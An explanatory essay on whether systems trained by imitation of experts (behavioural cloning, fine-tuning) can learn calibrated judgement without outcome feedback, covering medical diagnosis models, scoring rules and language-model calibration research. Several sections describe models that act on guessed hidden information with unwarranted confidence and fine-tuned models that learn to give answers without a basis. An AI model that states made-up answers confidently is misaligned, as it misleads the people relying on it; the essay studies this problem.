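# Learning calibrated expert judgement from demonstrations without outcome feedback

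## What a demonstration shows and what calibrated judgement requires

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from records of people doing it. Engineers have used it for self-driving cars, robots and game-playing programs, and it is one stage in training the language models behind chat assistants. Its appeal is practical, since showing a robot how to grasp an object is simple, while writing a formula that rewards good grasping can be hard (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*). Such records rarely include outcomes. A hospital's files, for example, record what the doctors decided, but much less often whether they were right.

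A recent medical system shows the difficulty. *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* (Streiffer, Press and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 707,598 office visits by patients aged 65 and over at Penn Medicine, an American health system. Its neural network received each patient's laboratory results, vital signs, medications, earlier diagnoses and current symptoms, and learned to predict which of 669 diagnoses and 1,000 orders (blood tests, scans, referrals) the clinician entered that day. The team wanted to predict what fellow clinicians would do, "rather than an objective ground truth", because a definitive diagnosis in primary care is often too expensive or impossible to obtain.

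The network did this very well. On 104,799 visits from the final year, which the team kept out of training, its probabilities for diagnoses differed from the observed frequencies by about a quarter of a percentage point on average. But the gap had little room to be large, because clinicians typically recorded about four of the 669 diagnoses at a visit, so most of the probabilities were close to zero. A bigger problem is that the frequencies count the diagnoses clinicians entered, which may differ from the conditions patients had. If the network gives a group of patients a 60% probability of heart failure, that figure is compared with the share of them for whom a clinician entered heart failure. If clinicians overlook the condition in a third of the patients who have it, the network will reproduce those omissions and its score will be no worse.

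Streiffer and colleagues do not treat the network's performance as evidence that its diagnoses are correct. They note that clinicians commonly miss delirium, heart failure and depression in older people, and they call for studies of what later happened to the patients. They also had ten clinicians review 799 visits without knowing whether the diagnoses and orders came from a model or from the original clinician. The reviewers objected to the models' diagnoses about as often as to the original clinicians' (the models' orders fared worse). This is decent evidence that the diagnoses resemble a clinician's, but the review would not catch errors that the whole profession makes.

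The question is whether a system that sees only what experts did can learn judgement whose confidence matches its accuracy. This question is hardest for situations that no expert demonstrated. Human professionals are a natural comparison because they also start by watching others, and some of them later find out, case after case, whether they were right.

### Calibration and discrimination

Judgements are calibrated when their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so about 70% of claims made with 70% confidence are true. *Linguistic Calibration of Language Models* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a clinical language model that recommends Antibiotic A "with 60% confidence". If the model is calibrated, about 60% of the recommendations it makes with that confidence are correct, and the doctor can weigh the risk accordingly.

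Discrimination differs from calibration. It is the ability to give higher probabilities to cases that turn out true than to cases that turn out false, and a model can have either property without the other. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. The data covered 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. If one woman with a malignant tumour and one with a benign tumour are picked at random, ADNEX gives the malignant case the higher probability about 91% of the time. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the ranking, and therefore the 91%, unchanged, but no woman's estimate would exceed 1%. Surgeons who followed the often recommended threshold of 10% would then never perform the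 more extensive operation. Conversely, a model that gave each of the 894 women a probability of 49% would be calibrated on this group, since about 49% of them had a malignant tumour, but it would not help surgeons decide who needs which operation.

Calibration also depends on the cases a system is used on. If they differ from the training data, which is called distribution shift, probabilities that were accurate before can become inaccurate. The Penn network was tested under a mild shift, on later visits in the same health system, where many of the patients were the same people. A rural clinic in another country would be a much harder test. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes how a system that acts step by step can even cause the shift itself, because small errors carry it into situations the expert never got into.

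### The cloning objective

A demonstration records a situation and what an expert did in it, but not the result and usually not the reasons. Outcome feedback is information about how a judgement turned out, such as a biopsy result, a patient's recovery, or whether it rained. The Penn network had hundreds of thousands of demonstrations and no outcome feedback in this sense.

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behavioural cloning. One trains a model to predict the expert's action from the situation, then lets it act on its predictions. The resulting model is a clone. Write s for a situation, a for an action, and π(a|s) for the probability that the model assigns to action a in situation s. With M recorded pairs, training searches for the model that minimises

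−(1/M) × Σ log π(aᵢ|sᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the pairs. Santana derives this from the principle of maximum likelihood, which means choosing the model under which the expert's recorded actions were most probable. Each pair contributes a penalty. Say the expert ordered a scan. A model that gave the scan a probability of 90% pays 0.11 (with natural logarithms), one that gave it 50% pays 0.69, and one that gave it 1% pays 4.6. Whether the scan was a good idea appears nowhere in the formula.

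Supervised fine-tuning, which is further training of a language model on example answers, is behavioural cloning when the answers come from an expert. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) treat it this way in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, where the model is trained on questions with good answers and receives no reward. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) reach the same conclusion in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* by laying out the parts of the decision problem. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next word or piece of a word. The reward, which in chess would be winning, is missing, so developers have to construct it from data.

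Outcomes are often left out because including them would take too much work. In *ClinicNet*, Wang, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) built a system from the hospital records of 57,624 patients at Stanford to predict what doctors would order within the next day. They acknowledged that doctors make mistakes, so their decisions are not a true gold standard. They considered having experts vet the decisions and taking the patients' outcomes into account, but judged this largely infeasible for a data set of 35 million entries.

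### Predicting the expert and predicting the world

The penalty −log π(a|s) is called log loss. It is a proper scoring rule, a way of scoring probabilities under which reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Brier's work in 1950 on a score that forecasters could not improve by being dishonest. The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better for both scores.

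Why this produces calibration is easiest to see with one kind of visit. Suppose clinicians order a scan in 80% of such visits, and the model predicts a scan with probability p. Its average log loss is

−0.8 × log p − 0.2 × log(1 − p)

which comes to 0.545 at p = 0.9, 0.526 at p = 0.7 and 0.500 at p = 0.8. Setting the derivative to zero confirms that 0.8 is the exact minimum. Waghmare and Ziegel state the general theorem. The average of a strictly proper score is lowest when the forecast equals the true distribution of the recorded quantity, given what the forecaster can see. In cloning, the recorded quantity is the expert's action. With enough data and a flexible enough model, then, the clone is calibrated about what the expert would do.

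Real training stops short of that minimum, but calibration may not require reaching it. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) proved in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that a model achieves a form of calibration if no smooth adjustment of its outputs would reduce the loss by much. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give the example of a language model that is 70% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time. It could lower its loss just by reducing its confidence, and long training should find such an easy improvement. In their experiments, base language models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated on question-answering tasks, provided they answered directly instead of writing out their reasoning first.

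Training a model to copy text using log loss works well for some subjects. Text about the capital of France nearly always gives the right capital, so predicting the text is almost the same as predicting the truth. Where the text and the truth differ, log loss trains the model to match the text.

Suppose an expert writes "90% sure" beside each of 100 diagnoses and is right in 70 of them. A model that imitates the expert perfectly gives the same diagnoses with the same "90% sure", so the demonstrations contain no error for it to correct. Another 10,000 demonstrations, a better algorithm or a larger network would not reveal the overconfidence, because an expert who is right 70% of the time and one who is right 90% of the time can produce identical demonstrations.

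Somebody who knew the outcomes could see the error at once. Here is the average Brier score over the 100 cases for writing 90%, and then for writing 70%:

0.70 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.30 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25

0.70 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.30 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

Writing "50%" beside every diagnosis would also score 0.25, so by this measure the expert's stated confidence is no more informative than 50% every time. Under log loss it is worse, with a loss of 0.76 for writing 90%, compared with 0.69 for 50% and 0.61 for 70%.

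The scoring rule that favours the accurate 70% when applied to outcomes favours the inaccurate 90% when applied to the expert's words. A clone that is certain the expert will write "90% sure" has a log loss of zero on those words. A clone that divides its probability evenly between "90% sure" and "70% sure" has a loss of 0.69 on every case, and training will push it back towards 90%.

The confusion can arise even when a clone doesn't state its confidence in words, because people tend to read π(a|s) itself as confidence. Suppose doctors prescribe antibiotics in 95% of visits of a certain kind. A clone that gives prescribing a probability of 95% is correct about what doctors do. The share of those patients who had a bacterial infection is a separate quantity, and the cloning objective does not make the clone's probability match it.

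The Penn network probably owes a good deal of its skill to patterns in what doctors do. When Streiffer and colleagues removed the patients' earlier diagnoses from its inputs, its discrimination, averaged over all diagnoses, fell from 0.896 to 0.651 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Much of what it had learned seems to have been that clinicians tend to re-enter diagnoses already listed in the chart. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) studied the issue on 42.9 million hospital admissions, using models given only administrative data, such as demographics and the charges from the first day in hospital. These models discriminated between patients who died in hospital and patients who survived with a score of 0.89 on the same scale, close to published models with access to full medical records. What doctors do on the first day carries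 a lot of information about the patient, which is encouraging for learning from demonstrations, but a model that relies on that information may only be repeating the doctors' own opinions to them.

### What the record leaves out

Lacking outcome feedback is only one way a record can be incomplete. It can also omit the expert's reasons or some of the information the expert had. The Penn data probably lack some of all three. The training labels stop at the end of the visit, so a diagnosis that a specialist overturned a month later counts the same as one that held up. The team gave the network only the symptoms from the clinician's visit note, to match what the tool would have available in use, and this left out any explanation of why the clinician preferred one diagnosis to another. The clinician may also have acted on something nobody recorded, such as a patient's grey complexion or a daughter's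 remark.

That last kind of gap is hidden information, which is something the expert knew when acting that is missing from the learner's record. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works through a driving example in which hidden information makes a clone perform worse than the expert. The Alignment Forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* argues that it also makes the clone overconfident.

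Filling one gap does not necessarily fill the others. In the 90% example, the error remains even if the clone has every fact that the expert had. A registry of deaths provides outcomes without explanations. An expert can also write out the full reasoning behind a wrong diagnosis without anything in it revealing the error.

Researchers disagree about which of these gaps matters most. Some think copying is enough, because a clone comes close to the expert's own performance when there are plenty of demonstrations and the model can represent the expert, as Foster and colleagues prove for cloning with log loss. Others think confidence must be tested against outcomes, because the cloning objective, in the words of *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, "fundamentally does not incentivize calibration". A third group thinks the learner is missing the expert's reasons and should work out what makes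 an answer correct, as Joshi and colleagues propose, instead of picking up the expert's habits.

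## The view that copying experts is enough

If a clone did exactly what the expert would have done in every situation, its patients would fare as the expert's would, even if it never saw any results, because the results follow from the actions. This argument is the core of the case for copying. A real clone copies the expert only approximately, so its defenders have to show that the differences make results only slightly worse.

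### The maximum-likelihood guarantee

Foster and colleagues prove a limit on that cost for cloning with log loss. A policy, in their terms, is a rule that gives each action a probability in each situation. The learner starts with a set Π of candidate policies and picks the one that makes m recorded runs most probable. A run is a whole sequence of situations and actions, such as one patient's treatment from admission to discharge. Write J for the average total payoff that a policy earns over a run, R for the largest total possible, and |Π| for the number of candidates. If the expert's policy is among the candidates, and the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − δ

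J(expert) − J(clone) ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / m

If a run earns 1 when the patient recovers and 0 otherwise, then R = 1. With a million candidates, δ = 5% and 1,000 runs, the clone's recovery rate is at most 14 percentage points below the expert's. With 10,000 runs, it is at most 1.4 points below. Multiplying the number of candidates by a million raises the 10,000-run limit only to 2.5 points, because the limit grows with the logarithm of that number.

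The proof has two steps. Every run that a wrong candidate makes less probable than the expert's policy does counts against it, and these penalties multiply, so candidates that behave very differently from the expert soon drop out. After m runs, the remaining difference between clone and expert is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/m. (The measure is the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 when two policies produce the same runs equally often and 2 when they never produce the same run.)

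The second step limits how much payoff this difference can lose. A clone that departs from the expert at any point in a run loses at most R on that run, however long it is. Clone and expert face the same situations until the first departure, so the chance of a departure is the same on the clone's runs as on the expert's runs, which supply the training data. Older analyses used a cruder loss and allowed each error to spoil everything after it, which made their limit larger by a factor equal to the number of steps, or about 100 on a 100-step task. The improvement holds if the clone uses one set of learned weights throughout the run, as language models do.

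Training does not use the payoff. The guarantee holds for any bounded payoff that depends on the situations and actions, including one that nobody has written down, which makes it attractive in fields where good performance is hard to define. But it also depends on several other assumptions.

The most demanding assumption is realizability, which means that the expert's policy is among the candidates. A doctor who reacts to something the record omits follows a policy that no candidate can express. If the best candidate is only close to the expert's policy, some error remains no matter how much data there is. Foster and colleagues show that this error grows with the length of the run under the older loss, but not under log loss if the best candidate is close to the expert in a stricter sense.

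Counting candidates also works poorly for neural networks. A small network with a million 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 16 million possible settings, and with that many candidates the formula gives no guarantee until there are about 89 million runs. Foster and colleagues give versions for infinite sets that replace the count with a finer measure of complexity. For a linear model with d weights, the error is of order R × d/m. The formula is more useful for estimating how fast the error shrinks than how large it is in any real system.

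Human experts are rarely consistent, and a hospital's records combine the habits of many experts. When the expert's choices vary, the main part of the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes four times as many. Foster and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this in general, even one that can ask the expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches. The clone must also work under the conditions that produced the demonstrations, with the same mix of starting situations and the same consequences for each action.

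Their experiments met these conditions by design. The experts were neural networks, including one that makes a simulated stick figure walk and one that plays the Atari game Beamrider. Each clone had the same design as its expert but started from fresh random weights, so realizability held automatically. Longer runs did not increase the clone's shortfall in either task. In a third task, closing brackets in the right order, the shortfall grew with length, which the team attributes to longer sequences requiring a more complex expert. These results support the mathematics, but they can't show whether doctors or lawyers meet the conditions.

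The theorem also doesn't require a good expert. Suppose each run is a single diagnosis with a stated confidence, and the payoff is 1 minus the Brier score. The guarantee then covers calibration, but a good clone of an expert who writes "90% sure" and is right 70% of the time will end up close to that expert's Brier score of 0.25. Copying preserves the expert's calibration, good or bad, so it may be enough if the experts are already well calibrated and the clone will meet cases like theirs (though Joshi and colleagues dispute the choice of maximum likelihood where many different answers are correct).

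### The argument from scale

Some researchers think a model that copies people can outperform them. The best-known statement of this view comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist. In March 2023, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether a model trained to predict human text could ever do more than match human performance. Sutskever thought it could. He said, "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced the token, which is a word or part of a word.

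Sutskever reasoned that what people write depends on their thoughts, feelings and ideas, and on the world they are describing, so a model that predicts their words well enough must have learned something about those causes. One could then ask it what a person "with great insight, wisdom, and capability" would do, even if no such person exists, and it could extrapolate from the ordinary people in its data. He expected this to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

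He has also used the example of a detective novel in which the detective names the murderer on the last page. To predict that name, a model has to have followed the plot and the clues, so better prediction requires better understanding.

A weak version of this claim has some mathematical support. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) analyses how concepts that the text never labels, such as male and female or noun and verb, arise in a model trained only to predict the next word. They emerge as the main directions of variation in a table derived from which words follow which contexts. So prediction can uncover structure that nobody marked in the data, although grammatical categories are very different from the causes of a patient's breathlessness.

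Even if Sutskever is right about understanding, calibration doesn't follow. Log loss still rewards a model for reproducing a doctor's wrong diagnosis, even if the network represents the correct one. Asking the model for an ideal doctor's opinion might get it to give the correct diagnosis. But no ideal doctor wrote any of the training text, so training never compared that imaginary doctor's "90% sure" with anything.

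In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, the transcript of a second interview in November 2025, Sutskever still described the training text as "the whole world as projected by people onto text". But he now said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and he doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform them. He contrasted them with a teenager learning to drive, who needs about ten hours of practice and senses from the start how badly it is going. He compared this sense to a value function, which in reinforcement learning (training by reward) estimates how well things are going before the final result arrives. A few days later, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), he added that scaling would continue to bring improvements but that "something important" would still be missing. He declined to say what he thinks it is.

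### Calibration in models trained only to predict text

Measurements are better evidence for copying than Sutskever's argument is. The earliest ones used multiple-choice questions, where a model's probability for the next token (A, B, C or D) is also its confidence in an answer. Nakkiran and colleagues include Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) in this early work. They think there is strong evidence that models trained only on text are usually calibrated token by token. Confidence in free-form answers is harder to assess. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" begin with different tokens but give the same answer, so the probability of any one token is a poor measure of the model's confidence in Paris.

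Nakkiran and colleagues therefore asked each question 50 times and grouped the replies by meaning, using a second language model where text matching was not enough. If 35 of the 50 replies mean Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. They call a model semantically calibrated if this confidence matches how often its most common answer is right. They tested models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on school mathematics, competition mathematics and two sets of factual questions, in more than 650 evaluations. Base models were well calibrated in nearly all the tests where they answered in a word or a sentence.

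Larger models answer more questions correctly, but models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as much larger ones, and a base model's accuracy did not correlate with its calibration error. A weak model can be well calibrated by spreading its 50 replies over many different answers, so that its confidence is low and it is rarely right. These results fit poorly with the argument from scale, because this kind of calibration appears long before anything that resembles a deep understanding of the world.

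Nakkiran and colleagues propose that long training removes overconfidence because doing so lowers the loss. This explanation requires a language model to predict how its own answers will be distributed before it generates them. The model generates one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely as the eventual answer, it has to adjust its probabilities from the first token on. Predicting the distribution of answers is easy for a question about a capital city, but not for a long calculation.

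They tested the condition on base models with up to 14 billion parameters, using the school mathematics questions. For each model, they trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of the model's own answers from the question alone. The models whose answer distributions the add-on could predict were better calibrated. A developer could therefore use the add-on to anticipate poor calibration without an answer key, as long as the questions resemble the training text. Only one of the three steps in the supporting theory has a full proof.

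The condition fails when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Base models that did so on mathematics problems became underconfident. Their most common answer to a school mathematics question was almost always right, but many of the 50 replies disagreed with it, so their confidence was much lower than their accuracy. This is a problem for anyone who wants calibrated expert judgement, because difficult judgements call for reasoning.

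Later training matters too. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model, Mistral-7B. The first was the base model and the second had gone through supervised fine-tuning. The third had additionally gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the preferred one. The third was badly miscalibrated, and the other two were better. The comparison covers a single family of models, but it favours the copying view, since the versions trained purely by imitation kept more of their calibration. (Models that had gone through reinforcement learning and similar methods were often overconfident in the wider set of tests.)

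All of these tests score a short final answer. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, studied longer texts and found much worse calibration. They compared a model's entropy, which is its average uncertainty about the next token of its own text, with its log loss on text that people wrote. The two should be equal if the model is calibrated. Base models from four families continued Wikipedia passages, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. As the models wrote, their entropy kept rising, far above their log loss on human text, which stayed level or fell slightly.

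Scale helped very little with prose. By the fitted trend, a model ten times larger has about 11% less of this error on prose and about half as much of it on code. Cao and colleagues suggest that rare words are the cause. A model sometimes writes a word that appeared only once in its training data, predicts poorly what should come next, and drifts further from the text it was trained on. Ordinary language has so many rare words that more training data always brings new ones. The guarantee from Foster and colleagues does not rule this out, because it is useful only when there are enough demonstrations for the complexity of what the model is copying, and human prose is among the most complex things to copy.

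### Outcomes inside the text

It is unclear how much of the good calibration on short answers comes from copying, because the text that language models train on also contains many correct answers and outcomes. Textbooks print exercises with the answers at the back. A case report in a medical journal starts with the symptoms and usually ends with what the biopsy or autopsy found. Newspapers that speculate about an election in October report the winner in November.

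For these passages, predicting people and predicting the world are nearly the same task. A model trained on an exam question followed by the correct option receives exactly the penalty that a forecaster scored by log loss would receive once the true answer was known. Part of what looks like imitation is therefore training on outcomes, which the writer of the text supplied. Sutskever's detective novel example works because the last page names the murderer, so a model that gave that name a low probability receives a large penalty. Demonstrations normally record only the expert's judgement, like a police file that ends with the arrest and doesn't show whether the suspect was guilty.

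The questions that Nakkiran and colleagues used have the same advantage. The training text is mostly right about them, so a model that is calibrated about the text is also calibrated about the truth. Nakkiran and colleagues name TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, as a case where their theory does not predict calibration, because the correct answers do not follow the pattern of the training text.

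A model that learns only from people's answers can be too confident or not confident enough. Suppose 1,000 doctors answer a series of yes-or-no questions, each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A model that imitates the whole group gives the correct answer a probability of about 60% on every question. The majority is almost always right, so the model's leading answer is too, and 60% is far too low. Now suppose that the doctors all learned the same mistaken rule, and 95% of them give the same wrong answer to some of the questions. On those questions, the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 95%. The direction of the model's error depends on how the doctors' mistakes are related, and their answers alone are not enough to determine that.

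A defender of copying can accept all this and reply that it hardly matters in practice. If the results are already in the text, a developer who trains on enough text doesn't need to collect them separately. This is fair for subjects where people write down how things turned out, but it changes the claim from "copying is enough" to "copying is enough when the copied material includes results". The experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues can't separate the two claims, because they tested existing models and did not vary the training text. A direct test would train one model on a set of texts and another on the same texts with the answer keys, final diagnoses and reported results removed, then compare their calibration on questions whose answers appeared in neither set.

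The reply is weaker for specialised judgement. Fine-tuning a language model on the decisions in a hospital's files adds demonstrations, but few of them come with outcomes, much like the data behind the Penn network. The outcomes in published text are also a skewed sample, since journals tend to choose case reports for being unusual. A model that learned from these reports how often chest pain means a torn aorta would greatly overestimate the rate.

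## The view that confidence must be tested against outcomes

One argument for testing confidence against outcomes applies even if the expert is always right. In 2021 the AI researcher Leo Gao argued in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* that a clone can become overconfident when the expert has information the clone lacks.

### Guessing what the expert saw

Suppose 100 patients with stomach pain have identical charts, and 30 of them have appendicitis. A surgeon examines all 100, finds tenderness in the 30 who are ill, and operates on only those 30. Nobody records the findings. A model trained to imitate the surgeon from the charts and decisions will give each patient a 30% chance of surgery, which is the best prediction the charts allow.

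Problems arise when the clone acts on its probabilities. Language models usually choose words by sampling, which means picking at random in proportion to the probabilities. A clone that chose operations this way would operate on about 30 patients, but only about 9 of them would have appendicitis. The other 21 would have unnecessary surgery, and another 21 patients who do have appendicitis would be sent home. Always taking the most probable action is no better, because the clone would then never operate and would send home all 30 people with appendicitis.

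Gao describes the sampling clone as guessing the hidden information. Write h for what the surgeon found. The clone's probability for an action is an average over the possible findings:

π(a|s) = Σ P(a|s, h) × P(h|s)

where the sum runs over the values of h. Drawing an action from this average has the same effect as first drawing a finding at random and then doing what the surgeon would do about it. In effect, the clone imagines tenderness in 30% of the patients and operates on them as decisively as if it had felt it. A surgeon who had only the chart would examine the patient or order a scan. But the records contain no examples of a surgeon in that position, so the clone can't learn to do the same.

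Gao gives the example of a system that can ask people questions. An expert with plenty of common sense rarely needs to ask, so a clone with less common sense also asks rarely and guesses what it doesn't know. A clone that knows more than the expert copies the expert in gathering information it doesn't need, and then decides no better than the expert would. This is less dangerous than guessing, but it wastes resources and makes the clone look less capable than it is. The same clone can be too confident in some fields and too cautious in others.

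Giving the expert and the clone the same facts may not be enough, because they can also differ in reasoning ability. Gao imagines a task in which a calculator is available for a small penalty. An expert who is good at mental arithmetic will rarely use it, so a clone that is bad at arithmetic will use it just as rarely and get more sums wrong.

Gao worried most that nothing signals the failure. Engineers can put everything they think of into the record, but if they forget something, the clone guesses and carries on. He expected the problem to persist even in superhuman models, since greater ability doesn't change what the cloning objective rewards. He thought reinforcement learning should help because an overconfident system earns less reward, although a badly designed reward causes other problems.

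In this example, the clone's 30% is the correct probability of appendicitis, because the surgeon is always right. A clone that reported the figure and left the decision to someone else would be calibrated, and a hospital could use its answer to decide who needs an examination. The overconfidence comes from acting on a random draw and from the notes the clone writes to accompany that action. If the surgeon's notes say "definite appendicitis" before every operation, the clone will write the same before each of its 30 operations and be right about 9 times.

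### Mistaking one's own action for evidence

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) worked out how this second error arises. They imagine two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog, with both arrangements equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and opens that box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

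Every opened box in these records contains the prize. This causes no problems as long as the model only observes the expert's choices. It gives each box a probability of 1/2 before the expert chooses, and once the expert opens box 1 it correctly predicts a prize with probability 1, because the expert's choice reveals where the prize is.

Now the model has to choose for itself. It picks box 1 at random and then applies what it has learned:

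P(prize | box 1 opened) = 1

The model's uninformed choice has raised its predicted chance of success from 1/2 to 1, but the true chance is still 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

Their remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. An intervention is an action that someone sets from outside the process that produced the data, so it carries no information about anything that came before it. Researchers write it with the symbol "do". Opening box 1 then leaves the two arrangements equally likely, and the prediction becomes

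P(prize | do(open box 1)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

In the surgical example, the probability of appendicitis is 1 given that the surgeon operated, but 0.3 given that the clone operated.

Over many steps, the delusion can also lead to worse choices. Ortega and colleagues simulated a game with five slot machines, in which the best machine paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert played the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model imitated the expert for 20 rounds but was not told which machine was best. When it treated its own earlier choices as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs, because each choice made that machine look more like the expert's favourite. It learned only from the payouts when it treated its choices as interventions, and by the end of all three runs it was mostly playing the best machine.

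The same thing can happen in ordinary text. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The name is now part of the text from which the model predicts its next words. People who name an author have usually seen the paper, so the model continues as though Maxwell were known to be the author.

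Treating actions as interventions requires knowing which hidden facts influenced the expert, and records of demonstrations don't contain that information. Ortega and colleagues suggest training the model beside a live expert who knows the hidden facts. The model acts, the expert says what the right action would have been, and training penalises the model if it gave that action a low probability. Old records can't replace the expert because they show only what followed the expert's choice, so the rest of a record no longer applies once the model chooses differently. Even a data set containing every possible sequence of events would not help, and Ortega and colleagues left this as an open problem.

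In their calculation, the model reaches the correct answer of 1/2 without any feedback on its own choices, because it correctly represents how the expert's choices were made. Hidden information therefore shows that demonstrations are not enough, but it doesn't show that outcomes are the only remedy. Outcomes have the advantage that nobody has to know what was hidden. A model that opens boxes and sees the contents will find frogs half the time, and its prediction can fall from 1 to 1/2. Douglas and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions and their results eliminates the delusion, and in their experiments with simple games the delusion shrank.

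They also describe a case in which a model learns from records that include results and still misjudges its chances. Players choose a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. Among players who choose at random, those who start with a diamond win only a quarter of their games, because few of them play two more. A model that learns from these players and then imitates the winners will start with a heart two-thirds of the time. If it started with a diamond, it would always play two more and win, but its estimate of that opening reflects how other players continued. The model needs the results of its own games to correct this estimate.

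### Sutton's case against imitation

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, goes further than Gao. In a September 2025 interview, transcribed in Patel's *Richard Sutton*, he argued that imitation provides no ground truth. He said language models can predict what a person would say, but "they don't have the ability to predict what will happen".

Sutton thinks that learning requires some way to tell whether an action was right. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that earns reward. Someone who predicts an event can wait and see whether it happens. A system that learns by imitation has no such check, because when it later makes its own statements, it gets no information about what it should have said. Sutton doesn't even accept that imitation gives a system a useful prior, meaning an initial belief for experience to correct, because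 a prior has to be a belief about some truth and imitation doesn't define that truth.

Patel objected that a model predicting the next word also guesses, sees the answer and adjusts. Sutton replied that the next word is the model's own action, not the world's response to it. Patel then pointed to models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad through reward training that built on imitation. Sutton considers mathematics a special case because it is computation, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned from experience.

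Sutton has a strong argument about demonstrations in the strict sense, but he overstates it when he applies it to language models, because the text they train on also reports many outcomes.

Patel also raised the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on Arctic hunting. Catching a seal and preparing it safely takes so many steps that nobody could work them all out alone, so young people have to copy their elders. Sutton agreed, but called this "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". The example is a bigger problem for his view than he allowed, because the elders' method contains the results of many generations of trial and error, and people who copy it benefit from outcomes they never saw. But they don't learn from copying it how often the method fails, or whether it would work on a different animal.

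### Fine-tuning on facts a model doesn't know

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied similar reasoning to the facts that language models make up. According to The Decoder's report on a talk he gave in April 2023, he used the example of a fine-tuning question that asks for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, with the answer "Solo". If the model already has this fact from earlier training, it learns to answer with facts it has, but otherwise it learns to answer even when it lacks the fact. The people who write the examples can't prevent the second case because they don't know which facts the model has. Schulman predicted that the problem would also affect small models trained on ChatGPT's answers, because ChatGPT has facts that they lack.

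Developers can add examples in which the answer is "I don't know". Schulman thought this would teach a model the phrase but not when to use it. Goldberg (2023) restated the argument in more detail in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. He pointed out that a developer could easily train a model to avoid all questions about people, for example, but that this is different from training it to avoid the questions it can't answer. He and Schulman both concluded that models need reinforcement learning, in which made-up answers get bad scores.

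A commenter under Goldberg's essay cited evidence that complicates this view, from OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-wrote. In the paper, models that had only supervised fine-tuning made things up less often than models that then went through reinforcement learning from human ratings. Another commenter replied that this was true only of the largest model. Human ratings are also an imperfect stand-in for outcomes. Schulman said that they reward "what's convincing, what sounds right".

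Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the first controlled test of the conjecture on this scale in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*. They asked a Google model, PaLM 2-S, a large set of factual questions, many times each, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. Then they fine-tuned copies of the model on mixtures with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and they did little harm if training stopped early but a lot if it continued. A copy trained only on unknown facts initially answered 96% of the easiest test questions correctly (those the original model always got right), but only 56% after 50 passes through the data.

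The damage also spread to unrelated questions. For example, training on the locations of unfamiliar places could lead to wrong answers about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of giving answers without a basis, as Schulman had predicted.

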